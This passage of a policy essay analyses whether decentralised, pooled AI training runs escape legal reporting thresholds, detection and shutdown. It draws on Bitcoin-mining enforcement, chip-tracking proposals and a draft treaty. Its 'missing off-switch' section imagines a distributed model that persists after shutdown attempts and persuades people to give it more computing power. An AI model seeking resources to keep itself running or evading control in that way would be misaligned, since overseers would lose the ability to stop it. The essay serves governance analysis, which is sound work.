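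These cases suggest that contributors' liability in a training pool depends on what they receive and decide. Someone who rents out a machine for a fixed payment is a supplier. A contributor who is paid in voting tokens and uses them to help run the project looks more like a partner. Long's plan goes further, because contributors would jointly own a model and earn money by letting others use it, which is close to California's definition of a partnership. Of these arrangements, Long's gives contributors the most reason to join, but it may also expose them to the most liability.

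A volunteer pool is not a partnership, because a partnership must be a business run for profit. The volunteers might still count as an unincorporated association, which a regulator can sue. But under California law, members of a nonprofit association are not generally liable for its debts just because they belong to it.

In the Ooki case, the CFTC counted as members only those token holders who had voted. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented from the decision to sue, arguing that this test had no basis in the law and would discourage people from taking part in governance. Cautious members of a training pool would likewise leave decisions about safety rules to others if voting made token holders liable and staying silent did not.

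### When nobody can comply

The strongest case for the claim that pooling defeats thresholds is a pool with no organiser. An anonymous programmer could publish software that specifies the model and the training text, and then never return. Training would start automatically once enough machines had joined, and the machines would check one another's work.

In California, the programmer might still count as having initiated the training, since the definition doesn't require a continuing role. It is doubtful that the programmer also used the computing power. In New York, a regulator could argue that the contributors acted in concert by knowingly working on the same model. The contributors could answer that strangers who run the same program haven't agreed to anything. No court has decided either question for a training run.

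The EU's definition fits this pool worst, because it requires someone to release the model under their own name or trademark. A contributor who copies the finished model to a public website has supplied it, but arguably hasn't developed it or had it developed. The Commission might instead treat the first company that builds the model into a European product as the provider. Its guidelines do this when the original developer has barred use in the EU, but they don't cover a model with no identifiable developer.

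A court could stretch one of these definitions to cover somebody, though that person might be unable to do what the law requires. Anyone with assets can pay a fine, but a contributor with a gaming card who holds only a few of the model's layers can't test it for dangerous abilities or change how thousands of other machines train it. In the Ooki case, the regulator first reached a $250,000 settlement with a company, bZeroX, and its two founders, whose identities were known. The later judgment was against the DAO, which had no officers to carry it out.

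Even a willing coordinator would struggle to meet some duties. The provider of a model with systemic risk must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse. In a run like Covenant-72B, every contributor holds a complete copy on hardware the coordinator has never seen. The coordinator of a larger run might be able to comply only by admitting approved contributors or by splitting the model between machines. The law would then limit how open the pool could be.

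A pool without an organiser is still hypothetical, and even the Pluralis-8B run needed the company's own machines. In the EU, the fourth premise, that nobody in the pool would be a reportable party, is therefore false for the best-known pooled runs so far, ignoring their size. In California and New York it is technically false, since a coordinator would count as the developer, but a coordinator with little revenue would have such light duties that the result would be nearly the same as if the premise were true.

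Lawmakers could close much of this gap without new technology. California could copy New York's definition of a person, and both states could treat a developer as large if its compute would have cost more than a set amount, whoever paid for it. California could consider these changes as part of the Department of Technology's coming recommendations, which must cover how to keep the definition of a large developer aimed at "well-resourced" ones. The department must also consider whether outsiders can verify who falls under the law. The legislature wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

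### Why hardware thresholds are different

A pool of small owners avoids a hardware threshold because each owner's machines stay below the limit, so no one has to settle who is in charge of the pool. Executive Order 14110 set the limit for a cluster at 10^20 operations a second at one site. A server like those in the Covenant-72B run can perform at most about 3.6 × 10^16 8-bit operations a second, less than 1/2,000 of that limit.

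About 2,900 such servers could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days. Their combined capacity would be about 1.04 × 10^20 operations a second, just over the order's limit. The servers would have formed a reportable cluster if they had all been in one building, but their owners would have had nothing to report if each server had been in a separate building.

Lowering the limit far enough to catch each server would also catch many universities and ordinary businesses. The alternative is to add together all the machines that work on the same model, wherever they are. Someone who knows about all of them would then have to report the run, and in most pools that is the coordinator.

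## Whether a regulator could find and stop a pooled run

When nobody reports a run, a regulator has to discover it and then find someone who can stop it. The fifth premise is that a regulator would fail at this. Discussions of the premise often confuse open pools with secret runs by a single developer, although the two pose nearly opposite problems.

### Open pools and hidden runs

An open pool has to recruit strangers, so its organisers must announce it, publish the software that contributors need and keep sending out new versions of the model. Anyone with the right hardware could register for Covenant-72B, including an inspector. Each contributor downloaded the selected updates of all the others, and each update represented 11.8 million tokens of training. A single inspector could therefore have estimated the run's training compute from the number of updates, the tokens per update and the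 size of the model.

Compute structuring, in which one developer splits its own run to stay below reporting limits, needs no publicity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting payments to avoid anti-money-laundering checks. Such a run may be hard to notice, but it has an owner with staff and a budget, and investigators who identify the owner know whom to order to stop. With an open pool, they may know about the run from the first day and still be unable to reach anyone who can end it.

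Much of the research on hidden training concerns a single developer. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concluded from modelling that a developer with dispersed hardware could pass existing thresholds at extra cost. The model leaves out the difficulties of organising a crowd, such as recruiting strangers and checking their work. It also extrapolates from experiments to AI models 10 to 300 times as large, with up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman calls the extra cost "economically unpalatable" at present, and expects chip registries, whistleblowers and inspections together to make such runs detectable.

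### China's ban on mining

Bitcoin mining has tested enforcement against many scattered owners. China was the world's leading mining country when its government began crackdowns in 2021, followed by a blanket ban in September. In early July, the network's total hash rate fell to its lowest level in almost two years. It then rose by as much as 55% in two months, according to Fortune's *That Bitcoin ‘hash crash’ that happened when China cracked down on mining?* (2021). By January 2022, the United States had 37.84% of the total, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Much of the recovery therefore took place outside China.

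Mining also returned to China. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the network was zero in July and August 2021, Forkast reported. It estimated that Chinese miners were making 30.47 quintillion guesses a second in September and had 21.1% of the network by January 2022, second only to American miners.

The reported figure of zero is hard to believe. The Cambridge researchers relied on the locations of miners in four pools, which Blockworks' *China Reemerges as Top Mining Hub a Year After Blanket Ban* lists as BTC.com, Poolin, ViaBTC and Foundry. South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reports that their data suggest Chinese miners hid their locations until they thought it was safe to reveal them. Some of the mining that appeared to return may therefore never have stopped. The fall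 in the total hash rate is more reliable evidence that the crackdown worked at first, because anyone can estimate that total from how quickly blocks appear.

By late October 2025 China ranked third, with 14% of the hash rate, according to Hashrate Index figures in Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025). The ban was still officially in force, according to Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban* (2025). The two shares come from different organisations, so they don't establish a decline since 2022. In absolute terms, Chinese mining had grown. Epoch AI used a figure of about 943 quintillion guesses a second for the whole network around that time. If that figure is right, China's 14% was about 132 quintillion, more than four times the estimate for September 2021.

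It is unclear how much of this mining was hidden. A miner in Xinjiang told Reuters that new projects were under construction there, using electricity that the region could not send elsewhere. Canaan's sales of mining machines in China rebounded quickly. The planning agency that issued the ban did not answer questions. This looks at least as much like lax enforcement as successful evasion.

Bitcoin also encourages other miners to replace lost capacity, which a training pool may not. When Chinese machines went offline, the mining difficulty fell and everyone else's machines earned more bitcoin, which gave owners abroad a reason to add capacity. A training pool that paid out a fixed number of tokens each day would create a similar incentive, since fewer contributors would share them, but a pool of unpaid volunteers would just slow down.

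### Tracking AI chips

AI chips are easier to control at the source than most computer hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for monitoring on how few companies make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, two or three firms dominate the market for the special memory AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. China is building its own supply chain, but a newcomer can't quickly copy all of it in secret.

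The chips are also expensive. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on such chips to remain useful, because new training methods change how developers can connect chips but don't reduce the number they need. A large pool needs more computing than a data centre to train an equally good model.

Other differences make a training pool harder to police than a mining pool. A Bitcoin machine can only mine, so an inspector who finds one running knows what it is doing. A graphics card can also run games, edit films or answer questions with an existing AI model, so finding one proves very little about whether it is being used for training. Most of the machines in Pluralis-8B had consumer graphics cards. Controls on the supply of data-centre chips would do little about the cards that people already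 have at home.

### What each response would catch

Researchers and lawmakers have proposed several ways to find or stop large training runs. Most were designed for data centres, so their effectiveness against pools varies. The table shows pools of rented servers and pools of gaming cards separately, and compares both with compute structuring.

| Measure | Pool on rented servers | Pool on gaming cards | One developer splitting a run |
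|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on coordinators | the organiser, if known and within reach | the same | the developer, once found |
| Customer checks at cloud companies | contributors' names, but not their common project | nothing | linked rentals, if companies share records |
| Chip registry and location checks | owners and locations, but not use | nothing, unless they cover consumer cards | large holdings |
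| Limit of 16 H100-equivalents | owners of the larger servers | almost no individual owner | any site above the limit |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | an anonymous organiser, perhaps | the same | staff who know about the run |
| Rules on release and hosting | public release and commercial use | the same | the same, if the developer offers the model to others |

Legal duties for pooled runs are best placed on the coordinator. Every large pooled run so far has relied on one organisation's decisions, and usually on its servers too, so an order to that organisation would probably have ended the run. Stopping a run is harder if the coordinator is anonymous or lives in a country without a threshold. A regulator could then forbid people in its own country from contributing, but it would need a new law, because current thresholds place no duty on someone who only lends a machine.

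Customer checks would require cloud companies to identify who is renting large amounts of computing power. Kryś and colleagues say that work on these checks is moving too slowly, and that a split run will be hard to detect unless cloud companies share information. Even good checks are designed to add up each customer's rentals, but contributors to a pool are separate customers, each renting an ordinary amount for a purpose they may have no reason to hide. The checks would help mainly after a regulator had identified the pool and asked the companies which customers were taking part.

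A chip registry would record who owns each chip and when it changes hands or goes out of use. Rahman describes a proposed addition that would verify a chip's location by timing its reply to a message from a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Registries and location checks could give a regulator a list of owners to contact, but neither would show what the chips were computing.

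Another proposal would make each chip stop working unless an authority regularly renewed its licence. This is the only measure here that could switch off scattered machines without their owners' cooperation. But it would need chips with built-in security features, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) found that verification through such features still faces unsolved technical problems. Existing chips that are not secure enough might have to be replaced, which would take years.

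### The limit of 16 H100-equivalents

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose by far the strictest hardware threshold. Under their draft treaty to prevent the development of superintelligence, led by the United States and China, any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. They acknowledge that no political will for such a treaty exists today.

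They chose 16 partly because few individuals own that much hardware, and partly because smaller groups of chips are hard to find. They think intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

This limit would have applied to each contributor to Covenant-72B individually, because a server with eight B200s has the capacity of about 18 H100s. Owners of gaming cards would reach the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes first, but exceeding it would take 54 RTX 4090s with 24 gigabytes each. The draft also treats chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together". On paper, that wording covers an entire pool wherever its machines are, and closes the gap that Executive Order 14110 left by counting only machines at one site.

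The treaty's limits on training are even harder for a pool to meet. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, and runs above 10^22 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors physically present at the training facility. INTELLECT-1, Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B fall between the two figures. None was trained at a single facility that inspectors could visit, so the treaty as drafted would in effect have forbidden all three, although none came close to the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

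A somewhat higher limit would be easier to enforce but would exempt more machines that could be pooled. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that advances in distributed training may make it difficult to exempt even data centres with hundreds or a few thousand chips.

### Informers and hosts

Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as one of the simplest and most readily available measures. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting a secret run, the chance that at least one does is 18% for a group of 20 and 95% for a group of 300. In an open pool there is less to reveal, but a reward might persuade someone to identify an anonymous coordinator.

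MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that combining such measures would make it "highly unlikely" that a developer could keep an illegal run secret. That conclusion assumes that MIRI's proposed treaty is in force, with inspections and the cooperation of both the United States and China. Regulators in the European Union and California have nothing like those powers over machines abroad.

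Rules on the finished model would apply once someone publishes it or offers it to users. A regulator could order repositories to remove the model and cloud companies not to run it. Kryś and colleagues point out that even a freely available model needs specialised computing to serve many people, usually in large data centres that authorities can reach. Hosting rules could therefore keep an unreported model out of most commercial products. They would not remove private copies, and in a run like Covenant-72B, every contributor who trains the model already has a copy.

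### Costs to ordinary owners

To detect a pool of gaming cards through its hardware, a government would have to register cards that people buy for games or work. A location check on a home computer also reveals where its owner lives, and a licence that expires would let an official disable the computer of someone who had done nothing wrong. These measures would affect everyone with a suitable card, though only a few would join a pool.

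Baker and colleagues warn that verification can expose sensitive information, hold back innovation and concentrate power. They therefore limit their proposals to uses of thousands of chips over several months, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The size limit is awkward to apply to pools, because a large pool uses thousands of chips in total but each contributor may own only one. Applying the limit to each owner would exempt the pool, while applying it to the whole run would require inspectors to look into private homes.

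Scher and colleagues reject monitoring consumer computers as morally undesirable, and doubt that it is possible. But they estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below one H100 within three years to give the same protection. This is one reason they want to restrict AI research as well as chips, though restricting research would add to the intrusion.

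They accept that governments could abuse such powers, but reply that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. This argument is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is a real and fairly close danger. It is a poor argument for tracking gaming cards to enforce California's current law, under which a small developer's main duty is to publish a web page.

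The scholar Milton Mueller goes further, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. He considers AI compute "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which he regards as unrealistic at best. This is a strong argument against trying to supervise every machine, but a much weaker one against a law that only requires the organiser of a very large run to report it.

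### The missing off-switch

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* argues that nobody could shut down a model spread across many owners' machines the way a data centre's operator can cut the power, because the model would keep working as long as enough machines stayed online. Its author, Alexander Long, considers this the main new risk of the kind of system his own company builds. If the model earned money, contributors would lose income by leaving, and newcomers would have a reason to replace them. Long also imagines a model capable enough to persuade people to supply it with more computing power.

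A finished model would be harder to shut down than a training run. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 230,000 RTX 4090s for a hundred days. If authorities persuaded nine-tenths of the owners to leave, the rest would need about a thousand days, so a regulator could make the run impractical without reaching everyone. The finished model might have 900 billion parameters, or about 900 gigabytes at one byte each. About 30 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each could hold it, so removing nine-tenths of the pool would still leave far more cards than needed.

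Running a model on pooled machines is possible but slow. Long cites Petals, a volunteer project that ran a 70-billion-parameter model across its members' machines at up to six tokens (about four words) a second. Such a network would be enough to keep a model available to a few determined users, but it would not replace the data centres that serve millions, which remain subject to ordinary legal orders.

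Long describes how, in an emergency, outsiders who thought a training run dangerous could join it and deliberately spoil the work, though at considerable expense. This would help less as pools got better at detecting false work, because the checks that protect an honest run from sabotage would also protect a dangerous one. Long suggests that physically disrupting communications might then be the only remaining option. No existing run is close to that point, since each has had a coordinator who could stop issuing updates.

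### The case for leaving pools alone

Some researchers think governments have little to worry about for now. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, think only around a dozen companies own data centres with enough computing for frontier models, even across several sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already know who rents large amounts of computing. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, thought it was almost impossible to train a frontier model across ordinary computers.

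The ownership figures and the small totals of pooled runs so far support this view. But it concerns the frontier, and a pool could pass a fixed threshold while remaining far behind the largest companies. The article also predicted that linking many small sites would require large, visible cable projects, but Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B were both trained over internet connections. The article acknowledged that reinforcement learning could change this assessment because machines need to exchange updates less often.

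A regulator might also decide that a pooled run did more good than harm. Kryś and colleagues see decentralised AI as a possible counterweight to a few dominant companies. People could own a model together and train it on private data, such as their conversations or their cars' records, without handing the data to anyone. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if pooled models stay well behind the frontier and defences against misuse improve.

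Long adds that small countries could help design and own models they could not afford alone, and that public training methods would let users see what went into a model. But openness is not guaranteed. Teutonic-I's training data, for example, is undisclosed.

Governments may want to pool computing themselves. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) considers distributed training as a way for Europe to build frontier models even though its chips are scattered, power at any one site is limited, and member states are hard to coordinate. A general ban on training across distant sites would rule out such a project, while a duty to report large runs would barely hinder it.
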